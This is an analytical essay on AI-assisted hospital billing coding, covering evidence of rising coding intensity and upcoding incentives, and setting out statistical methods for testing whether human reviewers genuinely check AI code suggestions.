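American insurers mostly pay for a hospital stay with a single sum that depends on its diagnosis-related group (DRG). Many DRGs have severity tiers. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication can move the stay into a higher tier, which pays more because such patients usually need more care. If two women have the same caesarean and go home on the same day, the hospital can receive more for the one whose claim includes a code for anaemia from blood loss.

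One missed or wrong diagnosis on an inpatient case could make a $40,000 difference, says Tami McMasters Gomez, who runs coding at UC Davis Health in California, in TechTarget's *Amid staffing shortages, AI becomes medical coding's backup hire*.

When software suggests the anaemia code, a reviewer can accept it with one click, which brings in money. Rejecting it loses that money and may take longer. One passage is enough to support a code, so a reviewer who doubts one passage has to check that no other passage in the record supports it. An inpatient record typically contains 60 documents and 50,000 words, according to figures from the coding company AKASA in TechTarget's *AKASA launches AI for autonomous mid-cycle coding*. At 240 words a minute, reading it all would take about three and a half hours.

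The law gives hospitals a reason to reject unsupported codes. Hospitals remain responsible for their claims however they produced the codes, according to National Law Review, and may have to repay money they received for unsupported ones. But if a hospital only has to repay the money, it can't lose money on the code itself by accepting it. The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss when someone knowingly submits a false claim. Leaving aside fixed fines and legal costs, an unsupported code still makes money on average if the chance of being caught is below one in three.

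Coders don't usually keep this money, so the incentive has to reach them through their employer, which chooses the software, sets the targets and decides which records get a second look. Wennberg and colleagues found one company advertising an extra $13,000 a year per clinician from software that listens to consultations, and another promising a fivefold return on its coding software from the first day. A hospital that bought software because of such claims would probably notice if its coders rejected most of the suggestions.

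### Anaemia after childbirth

Wennberg and colleagues work with the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), whose member companies pay these bills and would save money if hospitals coded less. They analysed claims from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% elsewhere. The researchers chose the first group for its fast growth, so the selection explains part of the gap in growth.

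The paper's best evidence concerns anaemia after childbirth, because the code could be compared with a treatment. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

| Hospitals | Anaemia coded, 2022 | Anaemia coded, 2025 | Transfusion, 2022 | Transfusion, 2025 | Coded cases per transfusion, 2022 | Coded cases per transfusion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in the anaemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 5.0 | 10.3 |
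| Little or no growth | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 7.2 | 7.5 |

The fast-growing hospitals tripled their use of the code while transfusions rose by only 0.4 percentage points. But they had started well below the other hospitals, so they may have been missing real cases in 2022. If they had just matched the others' ratio of about 7.5 coded cases per transfusion, they would have coded about 9% of admissions in 2025. Catching up could therefore explain roughly five points of the 8.3-point rise in coding, but a little over three points need another explanation. This estimate assumes that the other hospitals code correctly, which nobody checked.

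Transfusion is also a narrow test, because American coding rules generally let a hospital report a secondary diagnosis that staff evaluated or monitored but didn't treat. Even the hospitals with little growth had seven coded cases for every transfusion, although BCBSA's announcement of the study describes the condition as one that "typically requires" treatment such as a transfusion. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* describes this anaemia as a common secondary diagnosis, especially after a caesarean.

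An audit of charts would be better evidence, and one Blue Cross company did one at a hospital system where coding of the anaemia had risen exceptionally fast, from 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. If those cases were typical of 2024, fewer than 5% of the system's maternity patients had the condition by those criteria. However, the insurer ran the audit with its own obstetrician, and Wennberg and colleagues don't say how many cases it covered or which criteria it used. The system was also an extreme case, so the result is weak evidence about other hospitals.

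Even a conscientious coder might have accepted those codes. In *The Feed*, hitdoc (2026) describes a patient with anaemia so mild that nobody would normally have mentioned it. The software put it in the draft note and the physician signed. The author also admits to signing notes without checking every detail. A coder who compares the anaemia code with the signed note will find that they match. To catch the problem, someone would have to look at the blood results and ask whether the diagnosis was worth recording.

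### The $942 million estimate and the hospitals' reply

A second BCBSA analysis, published in September 2026, found that the share of inpatient cases billed as complex rose from 37% at the start of 2023 to 40% at the end of 2025, according to Common Dreams' *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices*. BCBSA put the added cost to its members at $942 million over two years, about $653 million of it from secondary diagnoses that moved stays into better-paid groups. Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI* reports that the $653 million covered more than 55,000 extra complex cases, or about $11,800 each. At the hospitals with the fastest growth, more bowel operations counted as complex, but patients spent no more time in hospital and needed no more intensive care, transfusions or repeat operations.

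This is separate from the March study, which estimated that the childbirth anaemia code alone added $22 million. HFMA (2026), an association for hospital finance staff, reports that BCBSA's March research also produced a national figure of $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending over three years.

Hospitals dispute this explanation. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published in August before the second analysis, calls such claims "unsubstantiated" and says they ignore an ageing population and hospitals' legal, ethical and contractual duties to code properly. An ageing population might explain more complicated bowel surgery, but it can't easily explain why coded anaemia tripled among new mothers at some hospitals and barely moved at others. The argument that hospitals used to miss diagnoses is stronger, and the low starting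 rates in the table give it some support. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, Razia Hashmi, concedes that "there may be an element of correct coding there", though she thinks upcoding (billing for more severe illness than the patient had) is more likely.

The March study doesn't establish that software caused the rise. Wennberg and colleagues point out that the rise coincided with the spread of AI tools and list hospitals that announced purchases, but they don't compare hospitals with and without the tools. They also cite earlier research that found the same upward trend between 2012 and 2019, when people did most of this work by hand. Their cost estimate attributes the whole difference between the actual mix of cases and the 2022–2023 mix to coding, so it would count any real increase in illness as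 coding too.

### Six health systems with AI scribes

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* examined doctors' visits at six large health systems that had announced AI scribes, software that drafts a note from the recorded consultation. Each visit has a billing code whose level depends on how complex the decisions were or how long the visit took. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at the top two levels rose at all six systems, for example from 60.5% to 80.0% at one and from 42.9% to 57.6% at another. For returning patients, it rose by seven to 12 percentage points.

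The study has no comparison group. Its period also begins years before most of these systems could have used the tools widely, and a 2021 change in the billing rules moved the emphasis from documenting the history and examination to medical decisions or total time. Trilliant Health's own earlier research found that the second-highest code for returning patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits across physicians' offices in general between 2018 and 2023. The comparison isn't like-for-like, but it suggests that much of the rise would have happened without the scribes.

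Trilliant Health considers fraud unlikely, perhaps rightly, because it would take a conspiracy among software companies or physicians at unrelated health systems. Rubber-stamping would produce the same steady rise without a conspiracy if thousands of reviewers separately accepted whatever the software proposed and it tended to propose more than the visit justified. Allison Oakes, the company's chief research officer, says in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* that the effect depends on how the tools are "tuned". In the same article, an obstetrician in Arkansas says she and her colleagues still have to evaluate each note before it goes to the billing team.

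None of these figures isolates what reviewers do. A claim contains only the final codes, so an insurer can't tell whether a coder found the anaemia without the AI, accepted the AI's suggestion after checking it, or accepted it without checking. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy and called their effect on health spending uncertain. Some AI scribes don't keep the recording or transcript, so nobody can check the note against the conversation later. To measure the review, researchers would need the hospital's log of AI suggestions and an independent reading of the same records.

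### Reviews that only add codes

Medicare Advantage, the programme in which private companies cover older Americans at public expense, gives insurers the same incentive as hospitals to add codes. The government pays an insurer more for members with certain diagnoses. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at the federal health department, audited high-risk diagnosis codes that Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama had submitted. The medical records didn't support the codes in 247 of 271 sampled enrollee-years (91%), each covering one member for one year. The audit targeted types of diagnosis that are often miscoded, so the error rate across all the company's codes should be far lower.

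Many of these insurers also pay for chart reviews, in which someone rereads members' records to see whether the diagnosis codes are complete. The inspector general's 2019 report, *Billions in Estimated Medicare Advantage Payments From Chart Reviews Raise Concerns*, found that over 99% of the chart reviews it examined added diagnoses. It estimated that diagnoses found in chart reviews but not in any record of a service led to $6.7 billion in payments for 2017.

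A one-way review looks for codes to add but not for codes to delete, so reviewers may read every page and still leave false codes in place. The Justice Department alleged that Cigna reviewed charts this way, submitting the new diagnoses its reviewers found but not withdrawing earlier ones that the same charts did not support. Cigna agreed in 2023 to pay $172 million to settle these and other allegations.

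Hospital software could lead reviewers to add codes but never remove them, without anyone intending it. If the software scans records only for diagnoses that the coder missed, reviewers decide which suggested codes to accept, and nothing prompts them to question the codes already there.

### Counting additions and deletions separately

A correction rate is ambiguous even when money plays no part, and one-way review makes a high rate more misleading as a sign that someone is reading the records. In an invented example, a batch of records starts with 500 codes. The records don't support 60 of them, and 50 diagnoses that should have codes have none. Two teams review the same batch, and an independent auditor then establishes which codes were right.

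| | Before review | After one-way review | After two-way review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes added (supported by the record) | – | 60 (40) | 30 (28) |
| Codes deleted (unsupported by the record) | – | 0 | 30 (28) |
| Edits per 100 original codes | – | 12 | 12 |
| Unsupported codes in the record | 60 | 80 | 34 |
| Diagnoses still missing | 50 | 10 | 24 |
| Total errors | 110 | 90 | 58 |

Both teams made 60 edits, so a manager couldn't tell which had checked better by counting edits. The one-way team reduced the total number of errors, but it increased the number of unsupported codes, which bring in money the hospital isn't owed, from 60 to 80.

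Counting additions and deletions separately and comparing each with the audit gives two detection rates for each team, and the gap between them reveals the tilt. The one-way team found 40 of the 50 missing diagnoses (80%) and removed none of the 60 unsupported codes. The two-way team found 28 of the missing diagnoses (56%) and removed 28 of the unsupported codes (47%). A third of the one-way team's additions were wrong, compared with two of the two-way team's 30.

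The raw counts aren't enough without the audit. If the original coders left out many diagnoses and invented none, an honest reviewer would make many additions and no deletions. But if the software already searches hard for billable conditions, there should be few left to add and more to delete, and a team that deletes almost nothing should explain why.

In this scheme, rejecting a software suggestion counts as a deletion, and replacing one code with another counts as one deletion and one addition. Recording whether each edit raised or lowered the payment also helps, because replacing a code for mild disease with one for severe disease can raise the payment without changing the number of codes.

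The auditor needs to work from the record without seeing the reviewer's codes or how much they would pay, and to look for missing diagnoses as well as unsupported ones. An insurer's audit that only looks for codes to remove is also one-sided, because it can only lower the payment. For each code, the auditor should separately check whether the notes mention the condition and whether the patient's results support it. The anaemia codes might pass the first check but fail the second.

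### Coding with no reviewer

Some companies now propose removing the reviewer. In October 2026 AKASA announced software that it says can fully code an inpatient stay without human intervention, in as little as 90 seconds after the patient leaves. The company says coding a case usually takes 30 to 60 minutes. The article on the launch also cites a benchmark of four to six complex charts a day, or 80 to 120 minutes per chart if the day is eight hours.

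AKASA says that in its own evaluation, its software matched or beat human coders on key measures for the "bulk" of inpatient cases. Those measures include choosing the right DRG and the right main diagnosis. A correct DRG doesn't show that every code on the claim is supported, because one supported complication can be enough to put a stay in the higher-paying tier even if three others are unsupported. Human coders are also a modest standard for avoiding unsupported codes if they had the same incentive to accept them.

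UC Davis Health uses autonomous coding for radiology, where the work is repetitive and would otherwise often need the equivalent of 12 to 15 full-time coders. Gomez doesn't trust it with inpatient stays, because the cases are more complicated and mistakes cost more. She expects coders to become auditors of the software, and says the hospital will still need quality checks. The article on AKASA also says that such companies keep people involved to catch errors, so "no human intervention" may describe only the typical case.

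If no one reviews the codes, there are no corrections to count, so the audit is the only direct evidence of accuracy. A hospital with 20,000 stays a year (an invented figure) would need 15,000 hours to recode them all at 45 minutes each, but only 225 hours to recode a random sample of 300 for the audit. Suppose 15 of the 300 had an unsupported code that raised the payment. The best estimate would be that 5% of all stays have such a code, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. At BCBSA's figure of $11,800 a stay, those codes would add about $12 million a year, with a plausible range of about $7 million to $19 million.

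Unlike a review, the audit doesn't correct the other 985 or so claims that probably have the same kind of error. The hospital would have to find them, which is easier if the software keeps making the same mistake, because staff can then pull every claim with the affected code. They could also read the chart for every stay where a single secondary diagnosis moved the payment up a tier. That would catch the most expensive errors but miss the diagnoses the software left out, so the hospital would still need the random sample.

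A monthly count of each common code takes even less work. A rise in coded anaemia from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions would stand out without anyone opening a chart, and the hospital could have seen it in its own data before the insurer did.

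## What each measure of review shows and hides

No single figure in a review log, including the number of edits, shows whether reviewers check billing codes. Reviewers may work fast because the software is good or because they are careless. Frequent corrections can result from either careful reviewing or bad software. To tell which explanation is right, a service has to know how its measures depend on each other.

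Recent papers on human oversight of AI agree that appointing a reviewer isn't enough, but they offer less guidance on how to test whether the reviewer is effective. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and lists its evaluation among the field's open questions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test whether an organisation meets the oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act. The first is a checklist, with which an auditor might check whether anyone has warned the reviewers about automation bias. This is easy to confirm, but warned reviewers may still miss errors. The second is to have reviewers work with the system and count the errors they catch, which takes more resources and produces results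 that may not apply to other workplaces.

### Where the correction rate comes from

Let p be the share of suggestions that are wrong, d the detection rate, and f the share of correct suggestions that reviewers wrongly change. Reviewers change a fraction d of the wrong suggestions and a fraction f of the correct ones, so the correction rate is

**c = p × d + (1 − p) × f**

After the review, the wrong suggestions that nobody caught are still wrong, and the correct ones that someone changed are now wrong too. If reviewers properly fix every error they catch, the share of suggestions left wrong is

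**e = p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × f**

In the second stage of Levy and colleagues' study, about 15% of the suggested labels were wrong, and participants changed so few correct ones that f was close to zero. The median participant changed 83% of the wrong labels, for a correction rate of 12.5%, and left 2.6% of all labels wrong. The participant who accepted 58% of the wrong labels would have had a correction rate of 6.3% and left 8.7% of all labels wrong. The figures for labels left wrong are slight underestimates, because some people may have replaced one wrong label with another.

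Both participants saw the same suggested labels, so the lower correction rate does suggest that one was less careful. A service could make the same comparison by assigning letters to reviewers at random, which gives each reviewer roughly the same p. But this only shows differences between reviewers, so it won't reveal a problem if they all rubber-stamp, because their rates will match.

Without such a comparison, the correction rate is ambiguous. All three rows of this table give a rate of 2%.

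| Suggestions wrong (p) | Wrong ones caught (d) | Correct ones changed (f) | Correction rate (c) | Left wrong (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 80% | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 0% | – | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The first row is close to rubber-stamping, the second is careful work, and in the third every correction makes the record worse. To tell the rows apart, the service has to measure p or d separately. When f is zero, either one is enough, because d = c / p and e = p − c.

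To estimate p, it is better to audit a sample of the suggestions that reviewers accepted, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, than to ask reviewers how accurate the software is. In the first row of the table, 8.2% of the accepted suggestions are wrong, compared with 0.5% in the second. Reviewers' own estimates won't supply p. One of Levy's participants put the suggested labels at 95% correct but accepted only about 80% of them. Without such an audit, a service can follow *READY or Not* (2026), which treats the success rate of human review as something to either measure or state openly as an assumption.

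Published studies sometimes treat a falling correction rate as an improvement. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that clinicians overrode 87.64% of an AI system's diagnoses at first and 33.29% after the researchers introduced a scoring framework. For diagnoses with a confidence score of 90% to 99%, the rate fell to 1.7%. The paper presents this as a gain in trust and in agreement between the AI and the clinicians. But if the confidence scores were accurate, 1% to 10% of the diagnoses in that range were wrong. If 5% were wrong, the clinicians caught at most about a third of the errors.

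*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rate isn't necessarily good either, and recommends looking at the reasons for rejections and reviewing individual cases alongside the rate.

### Working back to the software's error rate

Epidemiologists use the same equation for imperfect medical tests, where the people who test positive are a mixture of true and false positives. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, and solves it for the true rate. In the notation used here, the solution is

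**p = (c − f) / (d − f)**

A service that knows d and f could therefore estimate the software's error rate from its ordinary log. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the equivalents of d and f from a separate set of items with known answers. In a coding service, planted errors mixed with suggestions known to be correct would serve as that set.

The estimate of the software's error rate is accurate only if reviewers catch planted and real errors at the same rate. Suppose reviewers correct 2% of suggestions and catch 80% of the planted errors. Dividing 2% by 80% gives an estimated error rate of 2.5%. If the planted errors were too obvious and reviewers catch only 20% of the real ones, the true rate is 10%.

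The estimate also becomes less precise as reviewers become less attentive. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that its variance grows as 1/J², where J is d − f here. If J falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the margin of error becomes about four times as wide, other things being equal. A log of corrections therefore gives the least information about the software when reviewers are barely checking its output.

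### Reviewer time per entry

Review time sets a limit on how much someone could have read. To measure it, a service has to remove idle time. Suppose a reviewer accepts nine codes in six seconds each and leaves the tenth open during a 20-minute break. The mean is 125 seconds per code and the median is six. The median better describes how the person works, but the service also needs a reliable total to calculate costs. It should therefore stop the clock after a period of inactivity. That period can't be too short, because someone reading a long letter may not touch the mouse for a minute or two.

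Time per letter is a safer measure of review than time per code. Levy's fastest participants did some reading after accepting the codes, and a log that timed only the acceptances would have left out that reading.

The spread of review times is also worth recording, because a reviewer who reads the source should take longer over long letters and doubtful codes. Nearly identical times are therefore suspicious. One physician using ChatGPT, for example, took six to nine seconds over every scan report. But varied times don't prove that a reviewer is careful. Neuse and colleagues suspect that some of the variation in their assisted times came from the review screen, which displayed long notes badly and made the evidence hard to find.

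A service that measures only review time will favour the reviewers who rubber-stamp fastest. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. The service therefore also has to measure the errors left in the record. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on AI note-taking, adds that the time spent producing and reviewing a note doesn't include the effects on people who use the record later. For example, a service could halve its review time but leave general practices to deal with the wrong codes.

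### Share of source passages opened

This measure, like the log of the students' visits to the drug reference, gives only an upper limit on how much checking took place. It is most informative for accepted suggestions, because a reviewer can reject an absurd code without looking at the letter.

If the screen displays the source passage automatically, the share of passages opened is always 100% and doesn't show whether reviewers read them. Reviewers who know that managers track the share can also inflate it by opening passages and closing them straight away. Recording how long each passage stays open helps detect this. A 40-word passage takes about ten seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a reviewer who closes it after one second hasn't read it.

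The rate at which reviewers open source links should be reported with a detection rate. It doesn't cover omissions, because a diagnosis that the software missed has no link to open.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests requiring reviewers to write a reason whether they agree or disagree with the software. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers are tempted to accept a code because accepting takes less effort, and this requirement would remove some of that temptation. But reviewers may type the same few words each time, and the typing makes checking take longer.

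### Detection rate

The detection rate is the most direct evidence that reviewers catch errors, but it has to be paired with f, because a reviewer who rejected everything would also catch every error.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) make a similar point in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither figure shows whether people were right to agree or to change their answer. Raees and Papangelis prefer to measure over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). In the notation used here, over-reliance is 1 − d and under-reliance is f.

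Some researchers combine the two into a sum or a ratio, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). A single score is convenient but can hide a large difference in the errors caught. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, overall accuracy hid such a difference for the AI explanations.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, helps explain such differences. It separates sensitivity, which is people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, from how much evidence they need before they act. For a reviewer looking for wrong suggestions, sensitivity is Z(d) − Z(f), where Z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

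Suppose 10% of suggestions are wrong. Anna catches 80% of them but also wrongly changes 5% of the correct ones. Ben catches 50% and wrongly changes 0.6% of the correct ones. Both have a sensitivity of about 2.5, so they are equally good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but Anna needs less evidence to reject one. She leaves 6.5% of suggestions wrong and Ben leaves 5.5%, even though Anna would look much better on detection rate alone.

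If the errors Anna catches are more dangerous than the ones she creates, her approach may still be better. A manager might be able to raise a reviewer's sensitivity with training or clearer source links, but a reviewer who can recognise errors and still rarely rejects anything may need more time or different targets.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used this method to compare screen designs. They asked 290 people in Britain to look at sets of 16 words and judge whether a theme was present. Some participants worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. People who saw only a recommendation were fastest, averaging 28.9 seconds, while those who explored the evidence without one averaged 48.5. But people with recommendations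 needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, which would make them more likely to report one that wasn't there.

A service that measured only time and accuracy would have picked the recommendation screen and missed this shift. Benk and Miller also conclude that expertise doesn't protect people from the shift, but their evidence doesn't go that far. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, and "expertise" meant how much they already knew about such tasks. Experienced coders might well respond differently.

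In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered before seeing the advice, so researchers can count how often they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Goddard preferred this measure. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* likewise recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. To record a first decision in coding, a coder must code the whole letter unaided, so a service could do this only for a small sample. Published detection rates are a poor substitute because 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

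### Omissions found by blind recoding

Neither c nor e counts omissions. To find them, a service needs blind recoding, in which someone codes a sample of letters without seeing the suggestions or the final codes.

The same exercise provides most of the other measures. Comparing the blind codes with the software's suggestions gives p, and comparing the blind codes with the reviewed record gives e and the omissions. Adding the log of reviewers' changes gives d and f, although a small sample may contain too few wrong suggestions to estimate d reliably.

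Health researchers have for years checked ordinary coding by having someone review records without seeing the existing codes. In an Australian study, *Reliability of Routinely Collected Hospital Data for Child Maltreatment Surveillance*, a health department drew a random sample of records. An expert auditor recoded them using a database that hid the existing codes, and then compared the two sets of codes. For *Field testing a new ICD coding system*, six nurses in Canada read entire charts to look for specific health conditions without seeing the assigned codes. The nurses' method would suit a service mainly concerned with a few important diagnoses.

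A blind recoder will miss some entries too. Suppose the recoder finds 100 valid entries in a sample of letters, and the reviewed record contains 85 of them. The record also contains 17 valid entries that the recoder missed, so it has 102 in all. If the recoder's misses are unrelated to the reviewers' misses, the record should contain about 85% of all valid entries, so the true total is about 102 / 0.85 = 120. The recoder and the record found 117 different entries between them, so about three are missing from both. Ecologists use this calculation to estimate animal populations.

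The estimate of three is probably too low. A diagnosis buried in a list of medicines is easy for anyone to overlook, so the recoder and the reviewers are likely to miss some of the same diagnoses.

How a study counts blanks can hide these shared omissions. In *Data accuracy in the Ontario birth Registry*, auditors abstracted charts a second time and counted an item missing from both versions as agreement. That is sensible when the chart contains nothing to record, but it also counts as agreement when both people overlooked the same fact.

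The number of omissions should also be compared with the number of entries that ought to be in the record. Five missing diagnoses would be a serious problem in ten short letters, but not in 500 long ones.

### Agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers who see the same suggestions can agree because they both checked them or because neither did. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong. If both reviewers accept everything, they agree 100% of the time and each leaves 100 errors. If each independently catches 80 of the errors and they make the same corrections, they disagree on about 32 suggestions. Their agreement falls to 96.8%, but each leaves only 20 errors.

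Statistics such as Cohen's kappa adjust for the agreement that two people would reach by chance, but not for agreement caused by a suggestion that influenced both of them, as may have happened in Gallifant and colleagues' study.

Agreement is more useful when people work without suggestions, because it shows how open the letters are to interpretation, as it did for the rheumatologists in Salford. A service can use this to estimate roughly how many differences to expect between its blind recoder and its reviewers even when everyone is careful.

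### Four patterns, and the two that look alike

The table shows these measures together for invented examples in which reviewers never change a correct suggestion. In the last row, reviewers still check the suggestions carefully.

| Pattern | Suggestions wrong | Time per entry | Passages opened | Correction rate | Detection rate | Suggestions left wrong | Omissions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
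| Careful checking | 10% | Moderate | Most | 8% | 80% | 2% | Some |
| Rubber-stamping | 10% | Short | Few | 1% | 10% | 9% | Nearly all that the software missed |
| Redoing | 10% | Close to unaided coding | Nearly all | 9.5% | 95% | 0.5% | Few |
| Very accurate software | 1.25% | Short | Most | 1% | 80% | 0.25% | Few, if the software is also thorough |

Rubber-stamping and very accurate software both produce short review times and a correction rate of 1%. Rubber-stampers are quick because they read little, and they make few corrections because they miss most errors. Careful reviewers using accurate software can be nearly as quick, because a good link takes them straight to a passage that confirms the code, and they seldom have anything to fix. If they leave correct suggestions alone, their correction rate can't exceed 1.25%, the share of suggestions that are wrong.

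If reviewers correct 1% of the AI's suggestions, they may have caught 80% of the errors when 1.25% of suggestions were wrong, or 10% of the errors when 10% were wrong. The share of passages they opened is a useful clue to which happened, but blind recoding is more reliable because it shows how many suggestions were wrong. Planted errors would show what share of mistakes reviewers catch.

Both can be true if reviewers have stopped checking because the software is so accurate. That may be acceptable until an update makes the software worse. The reviewers would then probably miss most of the new errors. A service in this position should either get reviewers checking again or stop paying for review and rely on audits.

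Redoing the work is easier to recognise because it takes about as long as unaided coding. But time alone doesn't prove that a reviewer redid the work, as the results for Parikh's coordinators suggest.

### When the reference standard is wrong

All these calculations depend on a reference standard, a set of answers treated as correct. Mistakes in it matter most when the software makes few errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong and reviewers catch 16 of them, a detection rate of 80%. Suppose also that the reference is right about those 20 but wrong about 49 of the 980 correct suggestions, or 5%. It will then look as if 69 suggestions were wrong instead of 20. Reviewers were right to leave those 49 alone, but they will appear to have missed 53 errors instead of four, and their measured detection rate will be only 23% (16 of 69).

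Many coding audits treat the more senior coder's answer as correct. Canada's national health data agency has specialists from outside the hospital recode selected charts, and *Development and validation of data quality rules in administrative health data* treats their codes as the reference standard because they are highly trained. In *Potential loss of revenue due to errors in clinical coding*, a study at a Malaysian teaching hospital, an independent coder with more than 30 years' experience recoded the records. Where the old and new codes differed, the researchers accepted the new one if a group of experts approved it.

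The Malaysian auditor had also trained the coders when the hospital set up its coding unit. Coders often learn habits from their trainer, and any mistaken habit they shared with the auditor would have shown up as agreement. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), a paper on correcting a language model's labels with human ones, states that the correction can't remove systematic errors that the human labels share.

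If experts review only the cases where the software and the reference disagree, they may find that the software was right, but they will miss any error the two share. The software's score can therefore rise but not fall. Experts should also review a sample of the cases where the two agree.

Experts who revise the reference shouldn't know whose answer they are judging. Levy and colleagues added a participant's label to their reference if they judged it correct, without knowing who had chosen it or whether that person had seen suggestions. Any leniency was therefore as likely to help the group that saw suggestions as the group that didn't.

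### Answers made with the suggestions in view

The software gains a larger advantage if the people who write the reference answers can see its suggestions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong and they notice only 60. The other 40 become reference answers, so the software scores 94% instead of 90%. Someone who codes the same letters without suggestions and gets those 40 right will be marked wrong on them.

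Errors that the reference coders missed also distort the reviewers' scores. If reviewers catch 45 of the 60 errors that the reference coders noticed and 5 of the 40 they missed, their true detection rate is 50%. The service will measure it as 45 out of 60, or 75%, and will count the other five corrections as mistakes. The measured rate is too high because the reviewers and the reference coders tended to miss the same errors.

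Schroeder and colleagues tested the effect with crowdworkers tagging quotes. They treated a tag as correct if at least three of five people had chosen it. The language model scored significantly higher against tags chosen by people who had seen its suggestions than against tags chosen without them. Tagging opinions leaves more room for influence than coding a stated diagnosis, so the effect on clinical codes may be smaller.

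A blind recoder avoids this problem but can miss a fact that the software finds. Copilot, for example, found one pain score that people had overlooked. A service can keep both advantages by having the recoder lock the blind codes first. Someone else can then compare them with the software's codes and reread the letter wherever they differ, without knowing which codes came from the software.

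## A worked measurement plan for one letter-coding service

A clinic can collect most of these measures in one study of its ordinary letters. Suppose five coders handle 80 letters a day between them, or 4,000 in ten weeks. They code half of the letters unaided and review the software's suggestions for the other half. The clinic then compares the two halves on the coders' time and the errors left in the record.

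### Randomise the letters, not the coders

A computer should assign each letter to an arm at random when it arrives, before anyone has read it. Every coder works in both arms, which avoids the main weakness of the Easy-ICD trial, where different people coded the long notes with and without the software. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a study that also randomised by case and used blinded adjudicators. The analysis should keep each letter in its assigned arm even if the coder ignored the suggestions, because otherwise coders could move the hard letters out of the assisted arm.

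The log should record active time the same way in both arms. Under Chomutare's protocol for the Easy-ICD trial, people were asked to finish in one sitting, and any interrupted session was discarded. A working clinic can't do this, because long letters are interrupted more often and discarding those sessions would leave mostly short letters.

To find the time saved, the clinic should compare the average assisted time with the average unaided time. *Counting the Bandages* recommends comparing averages because they show the effect on total hours. In its example, a tool makes the typical task 10.5% slower but cuts total hours by 10.4%, because it saves the most time on long tasks. As the paper also points out, this kind of study can't show which particular letters the software helped with, because each letter is coded either with the software or without it.

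At the end, someone recodes 300 random letters from each arm without knowing which arm they came from. At four minutes a letter, this takes 40 hours.

### Planting errors without risking a record

The clinic needs planted errors only if real ones are rare. If 30% of letters have a wrong suggestion, the 300 recoded letters from the assisted arm will include about 90 such letters, enough to estimate the detection rate almost as precisely as 100 planted errors would. If only 2% have one, the sample will include about six, too few for a precise estimate.

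Airports already plant fake threats in live work. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes a system that projects images of bombs, guns and knives onto X-rays of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the planted image, since the bag could also contain a real threat.

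A coding service can plant errors more safely by using prepared letters. Staff copy an old letter whose codes two people have already agreed on, attach it to a dummy patient, and replace one correct suggestion with a wrong one. The copy goes into the ordinary queue. When the coder presses "save", the program sends the answer to the study log, shows the coder the planted error, and deletes the copy.

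The program should have no way to write from a dummy patient to a live record. Safety then doesn't depend on someone remembering to undo an entry. People can't be relied on for this, as the summariser in the London case noticed a false diagnosis and still saved it. Each evening, someone outside the coding team should check that the program has deleted every prepared letter that coders finished, and stop the study if it hasn't. A service that can't guarantee that dummy patients stay separate from live records should plant errors only in training sessions. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a similar approach, in which clinicians faced deliberately unsafe AI advice in a simulation facility.

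Some prepared letters should have only correct suggestions. These show how often coders wrongly change a correct code, and they stop a coder who recognises a dummy patient from assuming that something is wrong. The time comparison should leave out all the prepared letters.

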